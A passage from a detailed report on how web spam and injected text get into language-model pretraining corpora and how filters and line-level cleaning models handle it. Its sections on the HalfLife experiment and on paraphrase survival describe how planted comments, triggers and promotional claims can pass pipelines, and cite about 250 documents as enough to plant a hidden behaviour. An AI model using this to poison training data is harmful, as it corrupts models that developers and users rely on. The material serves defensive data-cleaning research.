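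A researcher could get a direct answer by drawing a random sample of pages that contain polluted tokens and measuring how much of each page is spam. A page that contains only spam probably belongs to a spam site. The news page in mC4, where an article appears between two blocks of lottery text, is so far a single example.

### Why keyword lists go stale

The audit found two reasons why listing these phrases and deleting the pages or lines where they appear would miss most of them.

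Corpora have few polluted tokens in common. The 11 corpora contained 106,671 distinct polluted tokens, and 96.4% of them appeared in only one corpus. Just 252 appeared in at least eight. A developer who compiled a list from one corpus would therefore miss most of the polluted tokens in another, although the shared ones, such as the name of the Venetian casino, are often the most durable.

The vocabulary of spam also changes quickly. Zhang and colleagues compared the tokens in each year's Common Crawl snapshot with those of the next year, using the Jaccard overlap:

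J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

J is the number of tokens found in both years divided by the number found in either. If the two lists are equally long, the share of one year's tokens still present the next year is 2J / (1 + J), shown in the last column below.

| Category | Average overlap between neighbouring years | Share of tokens still present a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Normal content | 0.48 | 65% |
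| Video | 0.31 | 47% |
| Adult | 0.20 | 33% |
| Anomalous | 0.18 | 31% |
| Gambling | 0.15 | 26% |

About three-quarters of the gambling tokens are gone after a year. Some of this turnover is due to chance, because rare tokens may or may not appear in a given sample. But chance affects normal tokens too, and about two-thirds of those remain. General words such as 娱乐城 ("casino") last for years, while the names of particular platforms, such as 乐橙体育 ("Lecheng Sports"), appear and disappear. The team suggests that gambling and adult sites return under new names after the authorities block them.

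Some spam phrases consist entirely of harmless words. 菲律宾 means "Philippines" and 申博 can mean "apply for a PhD", but 菲律宾申博 is an online gambling brand. A blocklist needs the full name, because blocking either part alone would also delete pages about travel or doctoral study.

To make lists more durable, Zhang and colleagues released 630,684 tokens arranged in 92,972 trees. Each tree starts from a short phrase and branches into longer ones that contain it. The gambling brand is the root of one tree, and its branches add words such as "agent" or "official site". A filter that searches for the root would catch new phrases containing it, but would need updating whenever the business changed its name.

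## Following inserted text through the filters

Audits of a corpus find only the spam that the filters missed. To measure how much spam gets through, Graf and colleagues inserted comments into crawled pages and tracked the comments through the pipeline for Dolma 3, the corpus used to train the Olmo 3 models. They call their method HalfLife.

### From comment section to corpus

HalfLife estimates the three factors of the inclusion probability separately and multiplies them:

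P(include) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

For the first factor, the team scanned 181,857 pages from a December 2025 Common Crawl snapshot and detected comments on 3.4% of them. For the second, they replaced existing comments with their own text, a question and answer that together averaged 37.5 words. They then extracted the plain text with the tool Dolma 3's developers used, and 71.9% of the inserted comments survived. They posted nothing on live sites but set up private WordPress sites to confirm that a posted comment shows up in both the HTML and the extracted text.

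The third factor covers three stages of filtering. Heuristic filters check features such as length, repetition and blocked addresses. The English filters keep a page only if the language identifier is more than 65% confident that it is in English and the text contains at least two very common English words. A classifier then scores the page's quality, and the score needed to pass depends on the page's topic. The table follows 100,000 random crawled pages, assuming that someone comments on every page that allows it.

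| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| Inserted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| Page passes the heuristic filters | 28.8% | 704 |
| Page passes the English filters | 40.4% | 284 |
| Page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 134 |

The last three rates multiply to 5.5%, and the whole chain comes to 0.13%, or about one page in 750. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15%, but its stage figures work out at 0.13%.)

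Most of these losses have little to do with spam. The English filters drop six pages in ten, presumably because most of those pages are in other languages. If a developer who wanted every language skipped this stage, 13.6% of the captured comments would survive filtering and the overall figure would be about 0.33%. This assumes that the remaining stages remove English and other pages at the same rate.

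The heuristic filters also remove a large share of pages of every kind. *Olmo 3* reports that the heuristic and language filters used to build Dolma 3 together kept 15.4% of all documents. In HalfLife, 11.6% of the pages with inserted comments passed the corresponding stages. The gap is small and may only reflect differences between the samples.

Two other results suggest that filtering depends much more on the page than on the comment. With the original comments left in place, 7.2% of pages survived, and Graf and colleagues do not consider the difference from 5.5% significant. They also had GPT-4.1 revise the inserted comments over several rounds, with feedback on which ones had survived, but the survival rate did not significantly improve. One comment that survived was a claim that gravity does not exist in Australia. Its page had a quality score of 0.003, about 300 times the threshold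 for its topic.

The 0.13% is a chance per crawled page, so it is not directly comparable to a share of the corpus. Graf and colleagues point out that it exceeds Wikipedia's 0.067% share of Dolma 3's documents, but an attacker would have to comment on every page with a comment section to reach that scale. A more realistic target is 250 documents, which earlier research found sufficient to plant a hidden behaviour in a model. At 0.13%, that would take attempts on about 187,000 random pages, about 6,300 of which would have comments.

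The estimate may be too high because it treats every page with comments as open to an attacker. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comment systems, only 84,429 (23%) let people post without an account. If only those pages counted, the inclusion probability would fall to about 0.03%, though a determined spammer can register accounts. Some sites also block automated posts in ways that a saved page doesn't reveal.

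HalfLife also tested only short, fluent text in one English pipeline. A block of repeated gambling phrases might be less likely to pass Dolma 3's filters, though the same block passed mC4's much looser rules.

### Adverts and rewritten pages

Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages in Common Crawl to see why automated adverts fail to reach the extracted text. They found no text adverts, and about 93% of the slots were empty placeholders. An ad network fills a slot only when the visitor's browser runs a script, and Common Crawl saves the page without running the script.

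Some crawlers do run scripts, so the team fetched 10,000 of the pages again using one of these. Most slots now filled, but 75.9% of them loaded the advert in an iframe, a document that the browser keeps separate from the page's text. Another 5.6% contained text within the page itself, but no advertiser wrote any of it. About two-thirds of these slots held topics that Google suggests when it has no advert to show, and the rest held stray code.

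This result covers only adverts that a network places automatically. The team left out sponsored articles, affiliate links and banners that a site's owner sells directly. The text of a sponsored article is part of the page, so a few paragraphs that a newspaper sells to a casino could still end up in a corpus.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose. To see what would survive this rewriting, the team inserted four kinds of text into pages that had passed all the filters, then had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. Three of the four included a trigger, a nonsense string meant to set off the planted behaviour.

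| Inserted text | Pages | What the team looked for | Still present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters after a trigger | 257 | Trigger and random characters | 1.2% |
| A question repeated word for word after a trigger | 310 | The repetition | 1.0% |
| A harmful answer after a trigger | 300 | The trigger | 6.7% |
| The same harmful answer | 300 | The harmful content | 70.0% |
| A claim that one company is better than a rival | 300 | The claim | 65.3% |

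Rewriting therefore removes strange strings but tends to keep statements that make sense. It would probably break up a list of gambling phrases, though nobody tested that. It might well keep a sentence that calls a casino the most trusted in Asia, and reword it to read like an encyclopaedia entry.

### Address blocklists

The URL blocklist described in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* began as a tool for universities to block unsuitable sites and has about 4.6 million entries. Of these, 4.5 million are for adult sites and only 1,365 are for online casinos. If the developers of CulturaX used a list with similar proportions, that could help explain why gambling phrases outnumber adult ones in their cleaned Chinese text.

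RefinedWeb's developers tried the list on 832 million pages, and 0.73% matched. They manually checked every entry with more than 4,000 matches. Fewer than 100 domains were on the list by mistake, but they included blogging platforms and pop culture sites with thousands of pages each, so they accounted for a significant part of what the list removed. The developers took these domains off the list, which restored a lot of ordinary writing but also any spam posted on those platforms.

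The pipeline also looks for suspicious words in each page's address. Some words are enough to ban a page even inside a longer word, others count only as whole words, and milder ones such as "webcam" count only if there are at least two. This could catch a page that a hacker adds to a university site if its address contains a listed word. It can't catch text inserted into an existing page, because the address stays the same. Developers could add the hacked university's site to the blocklist, but they would lose all its genuine pages, possibly for years after the owner had cleaned the site.

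### Rules about repetition and common words

Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues (2023), in *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus*, describe a set of rules aimed partly at SEO spam. ROOTS is the corpus behind the multilingual model BLOOM, and 38% of it comes from OSCAR. For that part, native speakers of 13 languages chose the cut-offs. The rules most relevant to spam remove a page if it has:

- Too few closed-class words, meaning grammatical words such as "the", "of" and "and". Keyword lists have hardly any. The team found this one of the best signs that a person had not written the text.
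- Too much repetition, of either characters or words.
- Too many flagged words from a list for that language.
- Too high a perplexity, which measures how badly a small language model predicts the text. For ROOTS, the model learned from the openings of Wikipedia articles.

The character rule shows the care that such measures need. It counts every sequence of n characters in the document and calculates:

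repetition = (occurrences of the k most frequent sequences) / (occurrences of all sequences), with k = ⌊√N⌋

N is the number of different sequences, and using its square root for k balances two biases. Setting k to 1 would make short texts look repetitive, because their most common sequence makes up a larger share of the total, while counting every sequence that occurs at least twice would make long texts look repetitive.

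All these rules use shares of the whole document. Suppose a 1,000-word page contains a normal 940-word article and 60 words of spam, a four-word phrase repeated 15 times in a row. In the article, 40% of words are closed-class and no five-word sequence occurs twice. The spam phrase has no closed-class words, and one of its four words is on the flagged list.

| Measure | Article alone | Whole page | Spam alone |
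|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-class words | 40% | 37.6% | 0% |
| Repeated five-word sequences | 0% | 5.6% | 100% |
| Flagged words | 0% | 1.5% | 25% |

Any of the three rules would remove a page that contained only the spam. On the mixed page, the share of closed-class words is only 2.4 points lower than in the article alone, and a cut-off strict enough to remove that page would also remove a lot of ordinary writing.

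Fluent spam can pass the filters even without an article around it. A well-written paragraph recommending a casino has a normal share of grammatical words and doesn't repeat itself. The messages that AkiraBot generated for individual websites would pass for the same reasons.

RefinedWeb also filters individual lines. It discards a line if it is mostly capital letters, contains only digits or only one word, or is a counter such as "3 likes". It also trims phrases like "sign in" from lines of up to ten words. If the flagged lines hold more than 5% of the document's words, RefinedWeb discards the whole document.

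If the 60 spam words in the example were all in capitals on their own lines, they would make up 6% of the page, and the pipeline would discard the article too. With 40 such words, it would remove only those lines and keep the article. None of these rules would apply to spam written in ordinary sentences.

Perplexity filters also often mistake repetitive noise for valid text, according to Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025) in *Prior-Based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, since a repeated phrase is easy to predict after the first few times. Their alternative uses only how common each token is in the corpus, calculating the mean and standard deviation for each document and discarding documents that are far from the typical values. This took 15 minutes on a corpus of 6 billion tokens, compared with 216 GPU hours for perplexity, and the resulting models did better on average across 20 benchmarks. The method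 is good at spotting lists of nouns with no sentence structure.

The alternative still averages over the document, however, and what counts as "typical" depends on the corpus. When Seo and colleagues added Chinese text equal to 1% of the size of an English corpus, the filter treated nearly all of it as noise. With enough Chinese, the filter began to treat the language as normal. It might also treat spam as normal in a corpus that already contains a great deal of it.

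The share of documents removed by the ROOTS rules ranged from 5.2% in Basque to 48.8% in Bengali. The later audit of Chinese corpora found far less pollution in ROOTS than in OSCAR, which is some evidence that the rules worked. But ROOTS also includes a lot of Chinese text from other sources, so the filters may not explain all of the difference.

Developers can't simply tighten the rules, because the rules also remove technical writing. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), standard heuristic filters at their usual thresholds would have removed 80–88% of the tokens in web pages about science, code and mathematics. That is about 1.8 trillion tokens, or 13% of the whole mixture. *CuraWeb* (2026) lowers the minimum share of alphabetic characters from 0.80 to 0.26 to keep pages with formulas. Looser limits like this can also let through more lists of codes, prices and phone numbers.

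### Lists of flagged words

To avoid removing legitimate pages, the ROOTS team told native speakers to limit its word lists to words that always have a sexual meaning, and to leave out insults, words for race or sexual orientation, and anything with a medical, scientific or everyday use. The lists removed about 1% of documents in each language. They were not designed to catch adverts for casinos or unlicensed medicines.

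A broader list of blocked words catches more spam but also more legitimate text. The RefinedWeb paper warns that word rules like the one in C4 can easily block medical and legal pages, which is one reason RefinedWeb's filter looked for adult content only in URLs.

*Olmo 3* describes a strict rule for PDF files that removes a document if spam and SEO keywords make up more than 0.4% of its words. On a page of 1,000 words, five listed words are enough. The rule would easily catch the example page if its phrase were on the list. It could also remove a serious report on casino licensing if "casino" were listed and appeared five times. The same developers remove any web page that their filter for common spam phrases identifies.

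Word lists don't transfer well between languages, even when the translations are good. A Vietnamese word can have two or three parts separated by spaces, so a program that checks one part at a time will miss it. Laurençon and colleagues therefore also checked every sequence of two and three parts. For Chinese, they needed a separate tool to divide the text into words, and such a tool can split a new brand name in the wrong place.

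### Quality classifiers

*FLUX* (2026) argues that heuristic rules alone can't remove text with little meaning, and that this usually takes a model. Most developers use a quality classifier trained on two sets of examples. For Dolma 3, the good examples came from instruction data, chatbot conversations and ELI5, a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. The other set was ordinary web text that had already been partly filtered. The classifier therefore learned to tell explanations and chatbot answers from average web pages, and was not trained specifically to recognise spam.

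The classifier runs on fastText, software that averages the numbers it has learned for a document's words. In simplified form, each word has a positive or negative weight, and the average weight w gives the score:

score = 1 / (1 + e⁻ʷ)

Suppose that in the example the article's words have an average weight of 2 and the spam words −4. The article alone scores 0.88 and the spam alone scores 0.02. The mixed page has an average weight of 0.94 × 2 − 0.06 × 4 = 1.64, so it scores 0.84. The spam would have to make up a third of the page to bring the score down to 0.5.

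Other classifiers use only part of the page. The classifier used to build FineWeb-Edu, a version of FineWeb that favours educational pages, takes 512 tokens as input, or roughly 380 English words. If that input comes only from the start of the example page, spam at the end doesn't affect the score, while spam at the top makes up about 16% of the input.

A high score can also cause spam to be repeated. In one example, *Olmo 3* discards the bottom 40% of pages and repeats the top 5% seven times. An advert injected into an excellent article would be repeated along with it.

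Several recent papers question what a quality score measures. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, start from the score that an ideal classifier would give to a document x:

s(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_raw(x))

p_good and p_raw are the probabilities of finding such a document in the good examples and in the raw web text. The score depends only on their ratio. A kind of page that is rare in both but twice as likely in the good examples scores 0.67, which is higher than the 0.60 for a kind that is common in both but only 1.5 times as likely in the good examples.

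Nait Saada and colleagues trained models of 350 million parameters on text filtered with different sets of good examples. Stricter filtering generally improved the models' answers to school science questions. But with most of the sets, very strict filtering made the models worse at predicting the good examples themselves, sometimes worse than a model trained on unfiltered text. The researchers conclude that the classifiers help because they remove text typical of the raw web, not because the remaining text resembles the good examples.

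This is fairly reassuring about pages that contain only spam, which are common in raw web text and rare in any good dataset. It doesn't help much with pages that mix spam with legitimate text. The researchers also conclude that the scores are closer to a measure of style and subject than of deeper quality.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) tested the effect of style more directly in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* They had a language model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages as Wikipedia-style articles without changing the information, then scored both versions with three classifiers. Scores run from 0 to 5, and a common cut-off is 3.

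| Classifier | Average score, original | Average score, rewritten | Rewritten pages that passed after failing with 2 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The abstract gives about 7% for FineWeb-Edu, but the results section gives that figure for NemoCurator Mixtral. Either way, most pages that failed still failed after the rewrite. Some of the increase may be deserved, because a clearly organised page can teach more than a messy one with the same facts.

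Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz trace part of the problem to the training labels, which also came from a language model. Human readers scored 100 pages an average of 0.77 points lower than the model did. The researchers picked those pages because their scores had changed most after rewriting, so the gap on ordinary pages could be smaller.

If a pipeline rewrites pages before scoring them, an inserted claim may already be in the style that the classifier scores highly. But developers who rewrite pages have usually filtered them first.

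### Classifiers for harmful text

Some classifiers screen for harm instead of quality. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) introduces HarmFormer, which labels web pages as safe, topical or toxic for each of five kinds of harm. Topical pages discuss a harm without promoting it, as an explanation of drug policy does. A guide to buying drugs on the dark web is toxic.

The team measured precision (the share of flagged pages that are toxic) and recall (the share of toxic pages that the model flags). F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

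| Kind of toxic page | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Ideological harm, such as misinformation | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Sexual | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Illegal activities | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Self-inflicted harm | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Any toxic page | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

Most of the false alarms were pages that only reported a hateful statement or a violent act, so a filter with this fault would remove a lot of news. The model did much better on sexual content, where the correct label depends less on the writer's intent.

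These scores measure agreement with GPT-4o, which labelled the test pages and sometimes makes mistakes. On 491 pages labelled by experts, GPT-4o had a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.79. Google's Perspective API, a widely used toxicity scorer, had a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.51 on the same pages.

Precision would probably be much lower on a real crawl. Mendu and colleagues used only a fraction of the safe pages for training and testing, so toxic pages were more common in the test than on the web. If a third of the test pages were toxic, a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.81 would mean the model wrongly flags about 5.5% of the other pages. In Common Crawl, where the team estimates that 4.1% of pages are toxic, the same error rates would give a precision of about 0.4, so more than half of the pages removed would be harmless.

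The team also used GPT-4o to check what existing filters had missed, in samples of a million pages from each source. It classified 2.1% of C4 pages and 3.9% of FineWeb pages as toxic. The share of toxic sexual pages was 2.2% in Common Crawl, 0.5% in C4 and 0.9% in FineWeb. The share of toxic pages about illegal activities barely changed, at 0.8%, 0.7% and 0.9%, as one would expect from filters that rely on sexual and hateful keywords.

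HarmFormer works only in English and has no category for spam or gambling, so it would probably label most casino adverts safe. It processes at most 1,024 tokens, about 770 words, so it would miss the end of the example page.

The team's use of Perspective suggests a better way to handle mixed pages. They split each page into 500-character pieces and used the highest score of any piece. The 60 spam words in the example would fill most of one piece, so the rest of the article would no longer mask them. But a 1,000-word page has about 12 pieces, so a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces will flag about 11% of harmless pages of that length. Removing only the flagged piece would do less damage than removing the whole page.

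### Proposed repairs

Graf and colleagues suggest three changes to the pipeline and measures that websites could take. They don't report testing any of them, so the benefits and drawbacks are matters of judgement.

They first suggest treating comments separately from the rest of the page. Developers could strip comments out before extracting the text, which would block most of the spam that enters this way but also lose a lot of good writing. The ELI5 answers used as good examples for Dolma 3's classifier, for instance, are posts by forum users. Filtering comments on their own would save more of them, but a comment of 37 words gives a classifier little text to judge. Developers would also need to recognise comments reliably in the HTML. WordPress is fairly uniform and is on 85% of pages with comments, but 27.5% have some kind of generic form (a page can have more than one system). Neither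 approach would affect spam that a hacker puts in the article itself.

The second suggestion is to use provenance, meaning information about where text came from and who could have written it. A pipeline could flag or down-weight pages where anyone can post without an account. This needs the original HTML, since the extracted text may not show whether the page had an open form. It would also penalise small blogs whose owners moderate comments carefully, even if they had no spam, and would rate a hacked government site without a comment form as safer than those blogs.

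The third is to compare snapshots of the same page from different crawls and treat pages with new comments as riskier. Developers could extend this to the main text, where it might be the most useful of the three against hacks. Most of the infections that Liao and colleagues tracked lasted less than a month, so the spam would often appear in one monthly snapshot and be gone from the next. But the comparison would also flag live discussions and updated news stories, and it would miss spam that stays up for years or is on a page the crawler fetched only once. Matching billions of pages across crawls takes a lot of computing, although pipelines that deduplicate across crawls already do part of this.

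Websites could require accounts, limit how fast people can post, or use tools that detect repetitive comments. WordPress accounts for 79% of the pages where Graf and colleagues found open forms, so a change to its default settings could have a large effect. These measures would burden site owners and readers who don't want to register.

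## Training experiments that clean pages line by line

Document-level filters can't separate injected spam from the article around it, but developers can edit the page instead of dropping it. They can find the bad lines with fixed rules, a classifier that scores each line, or a small language model that lists edits to the page. Several teams have tested such cleaning by training separate models on the original and cleaned text and comparing their benchmark scores.

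### FinerWeb-10BT

Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter (2025), in *FinerWeb-10BT*, studied the bad text left in FineWeb after its usual filters. They gave GPT-4o mini 20,000 FineWeb documents, in batches of up to 15 consecutive lines, and asked it to mark each line as clean or name what was wrong with it. It could make up its own labels and produced 547. The team changed a label to "clean" if it appeared only once or mostly marked good text, which left 382. OpenAI's o1-preview then sorted these into eight categories, with some corrections by hand.

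| Category | Share of all 328,472 lines | Share of low-quality lines |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 86.24% | – |
| Formatting, style and errors | 4.00% | 29% |
| Bibliographical references | 2.67% | 19% |
| Promotional and spam content | 2.23% | 16% |
| Contact and identification details | 1.19% | 9% |
| Navigation and interface elements | 1.01% | 7% |
| Technical specifications and metadata | 1.00% | 7% |
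| Legal and administrative content | 0.91% | 7% |
| Offensive or inappropriate content | 0.74% | 5% |

The 2.23% figure is at best an upper limit on injected spam, because a shop's advert for its own products would presumably count as promotional too.

Two people checked 726 of the labels. Their agreement with the model averaged 0.70 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They saw the model's label before choosing their own, which probably raised the figure.

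The team then trained DeBERTa-v3, a much smaller model suited to sorting text, to apply the nine categories to 10 billion tokens of FineWeb. It chose the right category for 81% of held-out lines, with a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.91 on clean lines. Its average F1 across the nine categories was only 0.66, so it did much worse on some categories than others. These scores are hard to interpret. If 86% of the test lines were clean, as in the full sample, a classifier that called every line clean would have been 86% accurate. The test set probably had a smaller share of clean lines, since the F1 average would otherwise be impossibly high.

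The classifier gave each line a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be clean. Removing lines that scored below 0.5 cut 8% of the data, and removing those below 0.9 cut 25%. GPT-4o mini had flagged only 14% of lines, so the stricter cut must have removed a lot of text that it would have labeled clean.

Henriksson and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models, with 124 million parameters, on the original text and on both filtered versions, repeating each run five times. They tested the models on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most sensible of four endings to a description of an everyday situation. Models trained on either filtered version reached the best score of those trained on the original text about 6,000 steps earlier, out of 18,994, and finished with an average of 0.31. The paper gives the final gain as "0.1 points", but that would mean the models trained on the original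 text scored 0.21, below the 0.25 expected from guessing. The gain was probably nearer 0.01, or one percentage point.

The claim of equal performance with up to 25% less data is based on a comparison after one pass through each dataset, when models trained on the filtered versions scored slightly higher. The five repeats make it unlikely that the improvement was due to chance. But HellaSwag tests how well a model continues ordinary prose, which is what the filter keeps, so the result may not carry over to other tasks. The team also left a comparison with random removal for later work.

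This classifier is particularly weak against injected spam because it scores each line without using the rest of the page as context. A list of photo tags scored 0.0056, so a string of gambling keywords would probably score low too. But a customer's remark about liking the look of a shirt received one of the five highest scores in the published examples. A fluent recommendation for a casino could score just as high, even in the middle of an article about a school.

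### Models that write edits

A "line" of web text is often a whole paragraph, so deleting one can remove good sentences along with a bad one. An editing model can make smaller cuts. *Programming Every Example* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced ProX, in which a small language model reads a page and writes a short program of edits, such as "remove lines 3 to 5". Ordinary software then carries out the edits.

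They also measured the effects of page-level and within-page cleaning separately, using models of about 750 million parameters. Dropping bad pages with ProX raised the average score on ten benchmarks from 42.1 to 43.5, and editing the remaining pages raised it to 44.6.

A large model that rewrites web pages to clean them may add text that wasn't there. In *RefineX*, Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025) told a model with 72 billion parameters to clean pages only by deleting text. It still introduced about 19 new words per 1,000 tokens on pages that already had a quality score of 4 out of 5. The researchers therefore compared its output with the original pages and kept only the deletions as training examples for their own small editing model.

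Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *UltraX*, argue that deletion alone is too limited, because a crawler can also damage a page by running its lines together. Their editing model can use five operations:

| Operation | Effect |
|---|---|
| keep_all | Leaves the page unchanged |
| remove_all | Deletes the whole page |
| remove_lines | Deletes a range of lines |
| replace_str | Replaces a piece of text within one line, or deletes it |
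| add_line | Inserts a new line |

To train it, they had the large model DeepSeek-V3.2 clean two million pages. Software compared each cleaned page with its original and translated the differences into these operations. The team discarded examples with 20 or more operations or very long insertions, then trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on about 1.6 million of the remaining examples. The small model reads a page with numbered lines and writes only the operations, so its output is usually much shorter than the page.

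Its instructions are to remove material such as "SEO stuffing", menus, adverts, cookie notices and requests to subscribe. It is also instructed to keep text when in doubt, because "over-deletion is worse than under-deletion", and to delete a whole page only if the page has no informational value.

The team trained models of just over one billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens from each of five English corpora:

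| Corpus | Average score, original | After ProX editing | After UltraX | Tokens UltraX removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | 45.08 | 45.05 | 46.14 | 8.5% |
| RedPajama-v2 | 43.09 | 43.47 | 43.98 | 19.9% |
| AICC | 41.63 | 42.15 | 42.43 | 33.2% |
| Ultra-FineWeb | 47.45 | 47.28 | 48.14 | 3.8% |
| FineWeb-ProX-Doc | 46.89 | 47.19 | 47.93 | 3.4% |

The average gain over the original text is 0.9 points, a relative gain of 2%. Nine of the ten benchmarks used 1,000 questions each, and the other used more. The limited number of questions alone gives a score averaged over all ten a standard error of about half a point. The result for any single corpus could therefore be partly luck, but luck is unlikely to explain gains in all five.

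The instruction to keep doubtful text may matter most on good pages. When the team cleaned only the best-scoring fifth of FineWeb, the average rose from 45.08 to 45.36 with the instructions and fell to 44.77 without them. These differences are small enough to be noise, but they are in the expected direction, since excessive editing would remove more useful text from a trusted page with a little spam than from a page of junk.

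### Simple line rules

Rules are far cheaper than models. *FLUX* describes eleven of them. Five closely resemble the line rules in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*. The other six remove lines that:

- hold only a date or the label of a form field;
- look like program code or a navigation menu;
- contain a cookie notice or a prompt such as "Follow us".

None of the rules targets gambling, medicines or other common subjects of spam. Like RefinedWeb, the pipeline rejects a whole page if the rules remove more than 5% of its words. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) describes this kind of cutoff as a common part of line filtering. By FLUX's own figures for 10,000 crawl files, the line rules removed 1.36 billion tokens and the 5% limit removed another 2.99 billion, so most of the text lost at this stage came from rejected pages. The limit rejected about 15% of the pages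 that reached it.

FLUX's developers tested four versions of their pipeline with models of 530 million parameters:

| Filters | Tokens left | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Address and language filters only | 42.4 billion | 41.76 |
| With page-level filters | 23.4 billion | 44.24 |
| With five line rules and more page-level filters | 21.0 billion | 44.68 |
| With all eleven line rules, without the list of bad words | 27.2 billion | 45.45 |

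The last version has more text and a higher score than the two before it. However, each step changed several things at once, and the scores come from single training runs. The bad-word list had dropped whole pages, so removing it probably explains most of the extra text. The paper presents the line rules as a replacement for the list, but none of the eleven rules checks for bad words, so some adult spam that the list caught could return.

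Other line rules come closer to catching spam. *From Data to Device* (2026), a paper on a small German-first language model, describes a filter that removes lines that repeat themselves or use certain keywords too often. The pipeline in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) removes any line that appears more than six times in a batch of 30 million documents. Like other deduplication, this catches copied spam but not reworded spam.

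### A page before and after cleaning

The page below is invented, and the edits are what a good editing model should produce.

| Line | Before | Edit | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Home > News > Local | remove_lines | |
| 2 | best online slots bonus slots real money casino slots | remove_lines | |
| 3 | Riverside Library will reopen on Monday after eight months of repairs. | none | Riverside Library will reopen on Monday after eight months of repairs. |
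| 4 | Builders replaced the roof, which storms had damaged last winter. Play at LuckySpin77 today! | replace_str | Builders replaced the roof, which storms had damaged last winter. |
| 5 | The library will open from nine to five and has added a room for children. | none | The library will open from nine to five and has added a room for children. |
| 6 | For a fun evening after your visit, many readers recommend the friendly tables at LuckySpin77. | remove_lines | |
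| 7 | Share this | remove_lines | |

FLUX's rules would remove only lines 1 and 7. Those lines hold about a tenth of the words, which is over the 5% limit, so the pipeline would discard the whole page. If the article were four times as long, the removed lines would fall under the limit, and the pipeline would keep the page with all three pieces of spam still in it.

The FinerWeb classifier would probably remove line 2 as well. On line 4, it would have to either keep the advert or lose the sentence about the roof. Line 6 is the hardest for any method because it is grammatical and mentions the visit. An editing model that keeps text in unclear cases might well leave it in.

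### What the cleaning costs

FLUX filtered about a terabyte of crawl data in 48.5 CPU-hours, without the specialised chips (GPUs) that run language models. ProX needed about 192 GPU-hours for 60 billion tokens. At that rate, cleaning all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb would take 48,000 GPU-hours. UltraX's editing model is similar in size to ProX's, so it may need GPU time of the same order of magnitude.

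Creating the training examples takes extra computation, but developers need to do it only once. Bi and colleagues' large model took about 12,480 GPU-hours to clean nearly five million pages, or nine seconds per page. ProX took about a hundredth of a second per page, which is why nobody proposes using the large model to clean a whole crawl.

Cleaning saves a larger share of computing for larger models. Zhou and colleagues added up the computing needed to clean the text and train a model to a given score. The total was 58% of what the original text required for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and 94% for one with 0.7 billion. The same cleaned text can also be used to train many models, so the cleaning only has to be done once.

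### How much of the gain comes from removing spam

The experiments are good evidence that cleaning within pages improves small English models a little, but they don't isolate the benefit of removing spam. In the FinerWeb sample, 84% of the low-quality lines were something other than spam, such as formatting errors, references, menus and legal notices. If every kind of bad line did equal harm, promotional lines would account for less than 0.2 points of a one-point gain, a difference these benchmarks could hardly detect.

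UltraX's results for separate operations suggest that repairing damaged text also matters. On FineWeb, using only whole-page decisions and line additions or removals raised the average from 45.08 to 45.35, while using all the operations raised it to 46.14. The smaller gain may understate the benefit of removing lines, because the team produced the limited version by deleting operations from the model's finished edits, and some of the remaining edits may no longer have made sense.

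The UltraX paper includes an example of SEO spam, a page of strung-together phrases about children's bedrooms. UltraX deleted it, while ProX kept most of it. But the whole page was spam, so a document-level filter could have dropped it too. To test an editing model on injected spam, researchers could insert known spam into good articles, as Graf and colleagues did with comments, and measure how much of the spam the model removes and how much of the article it damages.

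In another of the UltraX examples, ProX deleted the specifications of a pocket watch and kept the advert for engraving it. Bi and colleagues checked their own model's edits with automatic quality scores. Of the pages that started with a score of 4 out of 5, the edits improved 12.7% and made 4.9% worse. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave UltraX's edits an average of 9.6 out of 10, but that score is not fully independent, because DeepSeek-V3.2 also produced the examples UltraX was trained on.

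Performance in other languages is largely unknown. Henriksson and colleagues warn that language models are less reliable in languages with little training text, and Zhao and colleagues list Chinese and multilingual text as future work. Chinese gambling brands with names made of harmless words would be hard for a model to recognize if it did not know the names. Zhao and colleagues' cleaning prompt for FineWeb also includes an instruction to delete blocks of foreign text that serve as SEO filler. That would help with Japanese keyword spam on an English page, but a similar rule in a multilingual corpus could delete half of a genuine bilingual page.

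## Training experiments that add junk or planted text

Cleaning a corpus removes many kinds of bad text at once. To isolate the effect of one kind, researchers can add a known amount of it to the training data. Some teams add junk with no message, such as random strings or trivial posts, and measure whether the model gets worse overall. Others plant text with a purpose, such as praise for one make of car, and test whether the model's output shifts to match.

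Most spam is very repetitive, and repetition matters in both kinds of experiment. Repeated junk seems to do little harm to what a model learns from other text, but a model picks up a message only after seeing it repeatedly.

### Junk and the facts a model can store

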